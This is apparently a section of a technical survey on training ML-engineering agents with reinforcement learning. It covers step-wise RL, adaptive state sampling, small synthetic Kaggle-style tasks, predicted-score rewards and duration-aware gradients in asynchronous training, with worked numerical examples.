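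In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) train a model over multiple turns, despite the extra time this takes. The model writes and refines GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, and the training spreads the reward across turns. The share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of a standard implementation. Kernels suit this kind of training because they usually run quickly.

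The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes another compromise, for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The developers train the agent on one turn at a time but compute each turn's advantage from the return of the whole trajectory. This keeps each training example short while still accounting for a turn's long-term effects. It reduces the memory and computation needed for the update, but the agent still has to complete every attempt, so it doesn't reduce time in the environment, which is the main problem for ML engineering.

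### The comparison with whole-trajectory PPO

Liu and colleagues compared step-wise RL with standard PPO on whole attempts. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model and made 39 updates, the number of full batches of 256 in 10,000 states. On held-in tasks, the average gain over the starting scripts was 18.01% with step-wise RL and 10.71% with whole attempts. On held-out tasks, the gains were 15.91% and 2.86%, respectively. The step-wise run also improved faster per hour of GPU time.

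Both methods updated the weights the same number of times, but not necessarily with the same amount of experience. At 256 examples per update, step-wise RL takes about 10,000 actions in total. The same number of whole attempts could take up to 15 times as many actions. Whole-trajectory PPO did worse even though it probably had more experience and certainly took more time. This is strong evidence that step-wise RL is the better choice on a small budget.

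The comparison is weaker evidence that step-wise RL produces a better agent in the end. Whole-trajectory PPO may have been far from finished after 39 updates, since it must assign credit for a result across 15 actions. It also starts every attempt from one of nine task descriptions, while the step-wise run starts from thousands of saved states, including late stages of attempts that a weak policy would seldom reach. The advantage may come from these varied starting points as much as from the shorter horizon.

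Two tasks, denoising documents and identifying whales, dominate *ML-Agent*'s held-out average and may also explain most of this gap. The gap adds up to about 130 percentage points across the ten tasks, and step-wise RL gained 125 points on those two. If whole-trajectory PPO made no progress on them, they would account for nearly all of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues object that step-wise methods lose the exploration that on-policy training allows and rely on offline proxies for the reward. The second objection doesn't apply to *ML-Agent*, where the current policy chooses every action and a real experiment determines the score. The first is fair with respect to states. If the policy discovers a new kind of solution, it can't practise the steps that follow, because training returns it to one of GPT-4o-mini's saved states. Zhou and colleagues' own results, with up to 20 steps per attempt, show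 that whole-trajectory training can work when experiments run fast enough for 100 updates.

### A pool of states that grows

In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *ML-Agent*, also train on single steps but let the policy generate the states. They argue that a fixed pool of states takes a lot of resources to collect and has limited variety, and that sampling from it at random wastes experiments on states the policy can't learn from.

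Each state in the pool contains a task, the current script and the history of earlier attempts, and belongs to one of three types. In a draft state, the agent writes a first solution from the task description. In a debug state, it repairs a script that failed, given the error message. In an improve state, it tries to beat the score of a working script. The agent's action is always a short plan and a complete program.

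Each run's reward contributes to the current update, and its result becomes a new state. A script that crashes is saved with its error message as a debug state, and one that works is saved with its score as an improve state. Each update uses eight programs from each of eight starting states, so it takes 64 runs and creates 64 new states. The reward combines the submission's leaderboard position with its improvement over the previous score.

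This largely removes the mismatch with the expert. When the policy repeatedly writes files with the wrong columns, those failures enter the pool and the policy trains on repairing them. As it improves, better scripts enter too, and it trains on improving those. A smaller mismatch remains because some states come from older versions of the policy and the sampling rule described below selects certain kinds of state more often.

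The pool of saved states only partly solves the problem of delayed rewards. If the policy lowers the learning rate and the score falls, the resulting script becomes a new starting point, from which the policy can earn a reward for lengthening the training. But it still gets no credit for lowering the learning rate, so it may not learn to take that first step even if it learns the second.

### Choosing which states to run

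With GRPO, a group of eight equal rewards produces no update. Cai and colleagues therefore give each state a score called its learnability potential, based on the rewards from the last time the policy tried it:

$$P(x) = \text{clip}(\sigma,\, 0,\, \delta_{\max}) \times \text{clip}(1 - \mu,\, 0,\, 1)$$

The group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first factor grows as the rewards vary more, up to a cap $\delta_{\max}$. The second, called headroom, is high when the average reward leaves room for improvement.

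The table shows the calculation for groups of four. The last two columns show how likely the sampler is to choose each state relative to a state with zero potential, at two values of a temperature $\tau$.

| Rewards | Deviation | Headroom | Potential | Relative chance, $\tau = 1$ | Relative chance, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
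| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Groups whose attempts all fail or all succeed get zero potential. The last two rows have the same standard deviation, but the one with the lower mean gets three times the potential. The potential peaks at about 0.32, when a quarter of the attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the formula favours hard states with occasional successes. Cai and colleagues set the cap to 1.0, which has no effect because rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

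They justify the first factor by arguing that a wider spread of rewards produces a larger GRPO update. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the update depends only on whether the spread is zero. A better argument for the factor is that large differences in reward are less likely to be noise, such as variation between random seeds.

The sampler turns potentials into probabilities with

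$$Q_t(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{\tau_t}\right) D_t(x)$$

The temperature $\tau_t$ controls how strongly the potential counts, and it falls as the pool fills up. With Cai and colleagues' settings, a pool of $n$ entries has the temperature

$$\tau_t = \max\!\left(0.1,\ 1 - \frac{n}{128}\right)$$

It starts near 1, where all states have similar chances of being sampled, then falls to 0.1 and stays there once the pool holds about 115 entries. Every update adds at least eight entries, so it reaches 0.1 within about the first 15 updates, and the sampler is at its most selective for nearly the whole run.

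The recency factor $D_t$ keeps a few promising states from using up the budget:

$$D_t(x) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{t - t_{\text{last}}(x)}{10}\right)$$

If the sampler chose a state three updates ago, it multiplies that state's chance of being chosen again by 0.3. For a state with a potential of 0.19, this lowers the relative chance at the lowest temperature from 6.5 to about 2. The chance recovers fully after ten updates.

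New states start with a potential of 0.1, above hopeless states but below promising ones. The sampler updates a state's potential only when it chooses that state again, so the potential can become outdated. A state that was too hard for the policy at update 50 may be ideal for training at update 300. No state's chance of being chosen falls to zero in the long run, so the sampler can eventually correct outdated potentials.

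The drawback is that the adaptive sampler still wastes draws. In a pool with 100 states at zero and 10 at 0.19, uniform sampling would make 91% of its draws from the useless states at zero. If we ignore recency, the adaptive sampler at its lowest temperature still makes about 60% of its draws from them. This raises the share of useful draws from 9% to about 40%, so each update contains roughly four times as many informative groups.

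### What each part contributes

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the 134 Kaggle tasks left in MLE-Dojo after removing the 68 that also appear in MLE-bench. Training took two days on 16 H200 GPUs, while 80 consumer GPUs ran the experiments. They then removed parts of the method and tested each version on the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks, with 12 hours per task.

| Version | Medal rate | HumanRank (× 100) |
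|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.3% | 48.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 34.9% | 55.9 |
| SFT | 36.4% | 57.8 |
| Without adaptive sampling | 42.7% | 62.7 |
| Without the growing pool | 45.5% | 65.8 |
| Full method | 51.5% | 71.1 |

Adding adaptive sampling alone to plain GRPO raises its medal rate by 10.6 percentage points, adding the growing pool raises it by 7.9, and adding both raises it by 16.7, so the two components appear to help in mostly separate ways.

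The evidence for combining the growing pool with adaptive sampling is stronger than the evidence for either part alone. Removing the growing pool lowers the medal rate by 6.1 points, or little more than one task, and removing adaptive sampling lowers it by 8.8. Either drop could be chance, because the full method's medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across three evaluations. However, HumanRank, which is less noisy, puts the three versions in the same order. All three evaluations tested the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

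The amount of training is also uncertain. The text of *AceGRPO* says every version was trained for 400 updates, but a table of settings lists 520 for the main run. The difference could matter because, in a separate experiment, the full method had reached a medal rate of only 37.3% after 200 updates. If it needed 320 more to reach 51.5% and the medal rate rose steadily, the last 120 added about 5 points, nearly as much as the growing pool appears to have added.

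Cai and colleagues built the SFT baseline from 14,000 examples taken from the full method's own training runs. It shows that imitating the successes of an RL run recovers over a third of the benefit. It doesn't show how the method compares with imitating a stronger model, and it doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning, which has to be run first to produce the examples.

Training also improved the model's first valid submissions, which bears on whether single-step rewards can teach long-term work. Before training, the model needed 18.5 steps on average to produce its first valid submission, and 10.7% of those submissions would have won a medal. After training, it needed 3.7 steps, and 27.3% would have won a medal. One would expect rewarding single actions to improve first drafts.

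But the trained agent also gained more after its first valid submission. From then to the end of the run, its medal rate rose by 24 points, compared with 17 for the untrained model. The untrained model mostly stopped improving within six hours, while the trained one kept improving throughout the 12. Some of this difference comes from a head start, since an agent with a working script after four steps has more time left to refine it. Still, single-step training didn't prevent the agent from making progress over a long run.

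Single-step training probably suits AIDE-style scaffolds, which undo bad changes themselves, better than ReAct-style loops like *ML-Agent*'s, where the model also has to decide when to undo them. Neither group has tested this directly.

### Asking for improvements half the time

Yang and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea in 2025. Half of their training prompts are for solving the task from scratch, and the other half are for improving an earlier solution, which is included with the output from running it. After each update, they add the new solutions to the collection used for later prompts. Like Cai and colleagues' pool, this collection grows during training, but they have no rule for choosing the most useful entries. Each action still receives only its own reward.

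The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks, with and without the improvement prompts. By their count, the prompts improved the final results on 10 of the 12, with an average gain of 8%. Their table shows better scores on 11, but on two of those the scores with and without the prompts differ by only 0.001. Leaf classification, where the error fell from 0.469 to 0.124, accounts for three quarters of the average gain. The runs from scratch varied widely on that task, and the average gain on the other 11 is about 2%.

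The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the improvement prompts on training either. At test time, the agent with these prompts writes a solution, revises it and keeps the better of the two, so the second try would help somewhat even if the model had learned nothing from the prompts during training.

Yang and colleagues also tried showing their model its failed programs, but it had little ability to debug them. Cai and colleagues' model was ten times larger, and its rate of valid submissions from debug states rose steadily during training. Saved failures are useful only if the model can sometimes repair them, because a group of eight failed repairs gives GRPO no learning signal.

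## Making each experiment cheaper

Step-wise RL saves time by running fewer steps for each update. Other groups shorten each run by shrinking the dataset or fixing the length of training, or they predict the result without running anything.

### Synthetic tasks with tiny datasets

Zhou and colleagues shrink the dataset with SandMLE, a system that uses language models to create machine-learning tasks with only 50 to 200 samples each. It starts from 60 MLE-bench competitions, the seed tasks, which average about 4.09 million samples. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the waiting to this volume of data. When they had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash write solutions for both kinds of task, the average run took 196.17 seconds on the seed tasks and 14.31 seconds on the synthetic ones.

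That is almost 14 times faster, but the datasets are about 30,000 times smaller, so most of the remaining 14 seconds is probably overhead that doesn't depend on the data, such as importing libraries and loading a pretrained network.

Zhou and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of keeping 150 rows of each real competition and discarding the rest, because the leaderboard would no longer apply. The people on it trained on all the data and predicted the full test set, so an agent with 150 rows might never reach even the median score. Shrinking real datasets also creates no new tasks.

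The leaderboard problem can be fixed by running a few baseline methods on the shrunken data and using their scores as new thresholds, as SandMLE does for its synthetic tasks. Using real data would also keep the irregularities of real measurements. The stronger reason for inventing tasks is that training needs many of them, and SandMLE turned 60 seeds into 848 training tasks.

### From animal photographs to road damage

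Language models, working in four roles, adapted one of the synthetic tasks from a 2019 competition to identify animal species in 196,157 training images.

The Data Strategist first removes the subject matter and keeps the structure, in this case image classification with 23 classes, a few of them common and most of them rare. It then looks for an industry that could produce such data and settles on cameras mounted on vehicles to inspect roads. To make the task harder, it adds motion blur. Finally, it writes a hidden rule that determines each label $l$ from the features $z$ of an image, plus noise $\varepsilon$:

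$$l = f(z) + \varepsilon$$

Here the rule computes the severity of the damage from the image's contrast and the proportion of its pixels that lie on an edge, and it determines the subtype from the texture.

The ML Developer writes a Python script that draws 147 road images and labels them with this rule. The script generates road surfaces from smooth random patterns and adds cracks and potholes. The images form sequences of up to five frames, and the blur increases with each frame, as it might from a moving car. The script also corrupts some labels by marking minor damage as "intact". It then trains several baseline methods of increasing strength and records their scores as the medal thresholds. It saves the test answers in a hidden file, along with a dummy submission of random predictions.

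The MLOps Engineer writes the grader, which compares a submission with the hidden answers. Most roads in the data are intact, so the grader uses macro-F1, which weights every class equally and would give a low score to an agent that labels every road intact. Gold requires a score of 0.68 and silver 0.55. The Technical Writer then adapts the original competition's description to the new task and lists the public files.

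An automatic check discards any task whose thresholds are out of order. When higher scores are better, a task must satisfy

$$s_{\text{gold}} > s_{\text{silver}} > s_{\text{bronze}} > s_{\text{median}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{gold}} > s_{\text{dummy}}$$

A task fails, for example, if its bronze baseline beats its silver one. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,200 specifications. Of these, 1,119 led to a working data script, and 1,106 of those also led to a working grader. The threshold check removed another 194, leaving 848 tasks for training and 64 for validation.

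One weakness of the check is that only the gold threshold has to beat the dummy submission. Suppose a task with two equally common classes has a gold threshold of 0.80 and a bronze threshold of 0.55, and the random predictions score 0.60 by luck. The task passes, even though an agent could earn bronze by submitting the same guesses.

### What the shorter runs make possible

During training, Zhou and colleagues allow 20 turns per attempt and 90 seconds per run. Each update uses 16 tasks with four attempts at each, or 64 attempts. If all the attempts run in parallel and every turn trains a model, the wait per update is about 5 minutes when a run takes 14.31 seconds, compared with 65 minutes when it takes 196.17 seconds. Over 100 updates, the shorter runs reduce the wait from four and a half days to eight hours, and total sandbox time from almost 7,000 hours to about 510.

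This makes on-policy GRPO practical. The current policy can run all 64 attempts in full before each update, so training doesn't need saved states from another model. Each attempt has a single reward, which depends mainly on how many thresholds the final submission passes, and all its turns share that reward. A file read in the third turn can therefore get credit for a better score in the tenth.

Zhou and colleagues claim that SandMLE enables large-scale, on-policy, trajectory-wise RL for the first time in ML engineering. Liu and colleagues had already run PPO on whole attempts in 2025, but only as a comparison, and they called it impractical. Their run had 39 updates on nine tasks, while SandMLE had 100 updates on 848 tasks, so the claim to be first is reasonable for large-scale training.

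Training on real tasks is also more feasible than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) later trained two small models with GRPO on multi-turn attempts at real MLE-Dojo competitions. The 4-billion-parameter model took 883 GPU-hours, which is less than five days on eight GPUs, and the 9-billion-parameter model took 1,174 GPU-hours.

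### Can 150 samples stand in for a real task?

Small test sets make scores noisy. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ and the test set has $n$ samples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a script with a true accuracy of 80%, the accuracy measured on 40 test samples has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The script therefore has a 29% chance of meeting an 85% threshold by luck.

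The agent can also try more than once. Its instructions tell it to grade its submission with a scoring tool and keep refining until it is satisfied. If it submits five scripts that are all truly 80% accurate and make independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 85% is

$$1 - (1 - 0.29)^5 \approx 0.82$$

Scripts by the same agent tend to make similar errors, so the real figure is lower.

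The road-damage task is probably even noisier. Under the ML Developer's instructions, the test set should be about a fifth the size of the training set, which would be about 25 of the 147 images. If these have to cover all 23 classes, most classes would have one test image or none. A single image could then move the macro-F1 by about 4 points, and the gap between silver and gold would amount to about three images.

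Some of this noise cancels out. The baselines that set the thresholds are scored on the same test images as the agent, so an unusually easy test set raises the thresholds too. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task with each other, and luck that favors no particular behavior averages out over thousands of attempts. The benefit of repeated grading doesn't average out, because it consistently favors attempts that submit many variants.

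Zhou and colleagues tested whether the tasks separate strong agents from weak ones. On 64 of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 92.9% of its comparisons with three other models, DeepSeek-V3 won 39.9%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25.5%. The gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be luck alone, but the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini could easily be chance, since each model had only 192 comparisons. The test shows that the tasks separate very different agents, but it doesn't show whether they separate the four attempts in a GRPO group, which all come from the same agent.

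Much of the noise also seems avoidable with a larger test set. Long runs are mainly due to training, and the agent's script only has to make predictions for the test samples, so adding more of them should add little time. The generator can produce any number of test images, and with 1,000 the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 1.3 points.

A larger test set wouldn't help if small training sets favor the wrong methods. With 120 road images, a simple classifier with a few hand-made features may well beat a large neural network, but with 196,157 images the network would probably win. The hidden rule behind the labels could strengthen this bias, because an agent can recover much of it by measuring edges and contrast, while photographs of real animals have no such rule.

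The comparison of four models doesn't address this concern, because it ranks agents, not methods. A direct test, which Zhou and colleagues don't report, would run the same scripts on small and full versions of a task and compare the two rankings. Their best evidence is indirect. The trained models won more medals in real competitions than the untrained ones, so at least some of what they learned carries over to larger datasets.

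Each run in these sandboxes is limited to 90 seconds during training, compared with four hours in the final evaluation. Zhou and colleagues leave any attempt that exceeds the 90 seconds out of the update, so the policy gets no practice in estimating how long a large network will take, saving its progress or deciding whether to stop a disappointing run. The policy can handle more turns than it trained with, since the 30B model's medal rate kept rising up to 30 turns, but this doesn't show that it uses a four-hour run well.

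### Fixed training budgets

Another way to keep each experiment short is to keep the real task but fix how long each model may train. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) does this with nanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters. In the original challenge, people compete to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. That time is an awkward reward because it varies widely, and a bad idea might never reach the target.

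Si and colleagues instead give every idea 25 minutes of training and use a proxy score, the reciprocal of the final validation loss:

$$r = \frac{1}{\text{loss}}$$

The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a score of 0.307, and the best solution's loss of 3.141 gives 0.318. This score was used both to train a model with reinforcement learning and to guide an evolutionary search, in which a model with frozen weights builds on its best earlier ideas. Only the best solution from the search was run on the original test. It reached the target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and 2.1 for the best human entry.

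Using the proxy therefore led to a solution that was also good on the real measure, but one solution isn't enough to tell whether the proxy ranks the others correctly. A fixed budget also favors methods that learn quickly at first over those that end up better after a long run. This does little harm in a speed contest, but it matters more in a Kaggle competition, where only the final score counts. The fixed budget makes run time predictable, but 25 minutes is still over 100 times as long as a SandMLE run.

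### Predicting which solution will score better

Experienced engineers can often guess which ideas won't work before trying them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether language models can do the same. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 solutions that agents had written for 26 tasks. For each pair, a model read the task description, both scripts and a report on the data, then predicted which script would score higher on the test set.

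DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the more complex script gave only 50.8%. In a comparison of different inputs, accuracy rose from 56.7% with no information about the data to 61.3% with the data report, which describes features such as severe class imbalance and their implications.

Real experiments are also imperfect. When Zheng and colleagues ran both scripts and chose the one with the better validation score, that script had the better test score only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek's predictions thus improved on guessing by about half as much as real runs did, and took seconds instead of hours. The predictions were less useful for larger groups. The model identified the best of five solutions 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

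Zheng and colleagues used the predictor as a filter and left its use as a training reward to future work. Their agent, ForeAgent, is a modified AIDE that proposes ten improvements, uses the predictor to choose one, and runs only that one. On five tasks, it matched AIDE's best results in a sixth of the time and in the end beat 6% more of the human competitors. The predictor's mistakes do limited harm when it is used as a filter, because the agent still bases its next step on a real score, but no real score would correct them if the prediction were itself the reward.

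Newer models predict experiment results better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them in October 2026 to predict the exact score a working script would get after a proposed change. Across 269 changes on eight MLE-bench Lite tasks, the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation in outcomes and got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time. Those of the weakest, Kimi K3, explained 13% and got the direction right 69% of the time.

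All five models underestimated large changes. On average, Opus predicted an effect about 0.6 times the true size. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation for classifying toxic comments, 43% for denoising documents, and 39% for identifying dog breeds. For one dog-breed script, it predicted that stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) would lower the score a lot, but the score rose by almost as much.

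These figures may overstate how well predictions would work within a GRPO group. Bansal and colleagues requested harmful changes for half of their dataset, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. In a GRPO group, every attempt aims to improve the score, and the differences are often small. On the other hand, they ran each change only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors may come from noise in the outcomes. They conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run but can't yet replace the experiments.

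### Predicted scores as the training reward

By August 2026, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues had developed WMRL, in which a frozen copy of the agent's base model reads each finished solution and predicts its score. GRPO then uses the predicted score as the reward in place of the real one. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beat on held-out MLE-Dojo tasks.

| Source of the reward | GPU-hours, 4B | Score, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B | Score, 9B |
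|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions with about 10% real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Training on predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement that training on real runs gave, and used less than a third of the compute. When about one group in ten used real runs and the rest used predictions, the agents did better than those trained entirely on real runs.

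The mixture needs two corrections to work this well. When Yang, Sarwar and colleagues simply combined real and predicted rewards, the scores were 13.5 and 16.8, below those from real runs alone. The corrections treat a predicted score $\hat{r}$ as the true score $r$ plus a systematic bias $b$ and random noise $\xi$:

$$\hat{r} = r + b + \xi$$

To reduce the bias, they compare predicted and real scores wherever they have both and fit a curve that converts predicted scores into estimates of real ones. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 actually average 0.5, and those with 0.9 average 0.55, training uses 0.5 and 0.55. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, so it can correct exaggerated differences but can't reverse a wrong ranking. If the predictor always rates large neural networks above decision trees on a task where the trees do better, the curve can at most give them equal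 scores.

To limit the effect of noise, each group with real scores gets extra weight in the update:

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat{\eta}^2}{\hat{\eta}_{\text{cal}}^2}$$

Here $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the predictor's current mean squared error after the first correction, and $\hat{\eta}_{\text{cal}}^2$ is its value at the end of a warm-up period. A group with real scores starts with twice the weight of a group with predicted scores. If the squared error doubles, this rises to three times the weight, and training depends more on real experiments.

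The method's savings are much more certain than its performance gains. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method approaches the same optimum as training on real runs, so the proof gives no reason to expect a better result. Their agents also performed better on a second benchmark, but all these comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models.

Predictions are even more useful when each experiment trains a language model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how language models are trained. They estimate that testing one proposal on a 486-million-parameter model takes 45 GPU-hours, so an ordinary GRPO run with 25,600 proposals would need about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over \$16 million. Their method, LM2LM, used predictions and 200 real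 experiments, which together cost about \$40,000.

The predictor is GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. In one version, Lin and colleagues never updated these results. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time after 16 training steps, but only 37% of the time after 128 steps, which is worse than chance.

The predictor's weights hadn't changed, but the proposals had, because reinforcement learning makes highly rated proposals more common, including those that the predictor overrates. For example, the predictor forecast that one change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a small model, would bring an improvement of 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalized scale, but the real result was −1.46. By step 64, proposals to make this change had grown from 30% to 79% of all NanoChat proposals.

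LM2LM counters this by periodically running some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the predictor's prompt. The first round exposed the bad optimizer change, whose share then fell to 8%. The predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69% throughout the run.

The choice of proposals to run matters. When Lin and colleagues ran the same number of randomly chosen proposals instead, the average improvement on held-out tasks with standard language models fell by more than a third. A random selection often leaves out the overrated ideas that training is about to reinforce.

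## When some experiments take longer than others

Smaller datasets and predicted scores shorten experiments on average, but run times still vary widely. On the same task, an agent might fit a linear model in a second or train a neural network for an hour. If every update waits for its slowest run, most of the hardware sits idle. For example, if 63 programs take 10 seconds each and one takes 600 seconds, machines reserved for all 64 are busy about 3% of the time.

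### Workers and learners

Asynchronous training avoids the wait for slow experiments by running experiments and policy updates separately. Workers sample programs from the policy and run them, while a learner updates the policy with whatever results have arrived. Cai and colleagues train their agent this way, with workers that keep running new programs from a growing pool of states and a learner that applies GRPO to the finished results.

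If the learner keeps updating while experiments run, it trains on stale data. At one update a minute, the result of a 30-minute experiment is for a program that the policy wrote about 30 versions ago. The ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ in PPO and GRPO partly corrects for this, provided that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the program. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the worker sampled it and now has a probability of 0.2. The ratio is 0.4, so the token gets 0.4 of its normal weight, which offsets the old policy choosing it 2.5 times as often as the current one would.

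Cai and colleagues also clip the ratio at 0.8 and 1.28 and add a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. Both measures keep updates small, but as data gets older, more of its tokens are already outside the clipping limits, so the learner can use less of it.

GRPO compares the eight programs written from one state, so it can't compute any of their advantages until all eight rewards are in. Each group therefore takes as long as its slowest program. Waiting keeps slow programs from being underrepresented within their group, but groups from slow tasks still arrive later than groups from fast ones, and the policy has changed more since their programs were written.

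Cai and colleagues don't measure how stale their data become or compare their system with a synchronous one. Their ablations remove only the growing pool and the adaptive sampling, so we can't tell from the medal rates how much asynchrony helped or hurt.

### Drift towards fast programs

Yang and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a standard distributed system. The task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. The score is the probability that the trained model ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

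The average run time of the agent's programs fell sharply during training. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple linear model, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64. According to the published version of the paper by Yang and colleagues, it had also tried a random forest (an average of many decision trees), which took longer and scored 0.65. With their full method, the agent later found a program that ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

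The agent therefore lost only 0.01 or 0.02 in score on this task, and scores from the full method had a standard error of 0.011 across three runs. The change in behavior is the bigger concern, because an agent that has stopped writing slow programs can't learn from them on tasks where they would help much more.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the drift: slow programs often time out, and in a distributed system they contribute fewer samples to the updates. Timeouts alone could be enough. In their experiments, a program that fails completely earns −10, while a valid one earns its score. The random forest's advantage of 0.01 disappears if it fails just one time in a thousand more often than the logistic regression:

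$$0.001 \times (0.65 + 10) \approx 0.011$$

### The duration-aware gradient

Yang and colleagues' remedy addresses the second reason, the number of samples. They assume that in a training period of length $T$, the system collects about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

samples of an action $x$, where $\pi(x \mid s)$ is its probability and $\Delta t_x$ is its run time. Its total contribution to the gradient is then

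$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\;\hat{A}_x$$

The division by $\Delta t_x$ gives fast actions more influence than their probability and advantage justify. Multiplying each sample by its run time cancels it, which leads to the duration-aware gradient:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \Delta t_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\,\hat{A}(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

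Suppose the policy writes a 1-second program 10% of the time and a 100-second program 10% of the time, with advantages of 0.1 and 0.2. The rest of its programs take 1 second and score worse. In 10,000 seconds, the formula predicts 1,000 runs of the fast program and 10 of the slow one. Without the correction, their total pushes on the policy are

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

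so the fast program gets 50 times the reinforcement of the slow one, although the slow one is twice as good. With the correction, the pushes are

$$1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 100 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 100 \times 0.2 = 200$$

which matches the ratio of their advantages.

In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each run time by the batch's average to avoid very large updates. This weakens the cancellation. In the example, most batches of 128 runs contain no slow program, so every run in them has a weight of 1. When a batch contains one, the average run time is 1.77 seconds and the slow run's weight is about 56 instead of 100. The bias shrinks from 100:1 to a little under 2:1. The slow run also carries 44% of its batch's total weight, so one lucky score can change the policy a lot.

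### Does the system really collect fewer slow samples?

The correction depends on the formula for $n_x$, which doesn't describe a worker that simply runs one program after another. Such a worker draws each program with probability $\pi$ and finishes it before drawing the next. Over a long period, the number of completed runs is

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\overline{\Delta t}}, \qquad \overline{\Delta t} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\,\Delta t_y$$

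The denominator is now the average run time over all programs. Since it is the same for every program, the counts are proportional to the probabilities, even for slow programs. Yang and colleagues' formula would be right if the slow program took up 10% of the worker's time, but 10% is its share of the draws.

In the example, the average run time is 10.9 seconds, so the worker completes about 917 runs in 10,000 seconds, including about 92 each of the slow program and the fast one. For each way of counting, the table shows the ratio of the push on the slow program to the push on the fast one, which should be 2.

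| How runs accumulate | 1-second runs | 100-second runs | Ratio without weighting | Ratio with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' formula | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 2 |
| One worker, in sequence | 92 | 92 | 2 | 200 |

For the sequential worker, the unweighted gradient is correct, and weighting by duration exaggerates the slow program's influence a hundredfold. Running many such workers in parallel doesn't change the long-run proportions. Yang and colleagues state that their weighted gradient is unbiased in a distributed system, but that can't be true for these workers.

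Training is biased against slow programs only if some runs are cut off or left out. With a short collection window, where the learner takes whatever has finished after 50 seconds and discards the rest, a 100-second program never counts. If the workers keep running unfinished programs instead, the slow results do arrive, but late and from an older policy. A time limit also removes slow programs, since a program that needs 20 minutes never earns its score under a 10-minute limit.

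The third mechanism is in Yang and colleagues' own algorithm, which samples more programs than it needs and updates the policy once a full batch has finished. Suppose it starts 256 programs in parallel, of which about 26 take 100 seconds and 230 take 1 second. If it updates after 128 have finished, the batch contains only 1-second programs. If it then cancels the rest, the slow programs never contribute.

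Duration weighting can't correct for programs that never make it into the batch, because there are no samples to weight. The statistically correct weight is one divided by the probability that a run is included in the batch. A program that is included half the time should count double, whether it takes a minute or an hour. Run time approximates that weight reasonably well only if a program's chance of inclusion is inversely proportional to its run time.

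### What the correction changed

The duration-aware gradient led the agent to slower but better programs, such as gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. Without it, the agent quickly settled on logistic regression. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent "stops favoring faster solutions", but they are more cautious in their ablation, because average run times still tended to fall during training.

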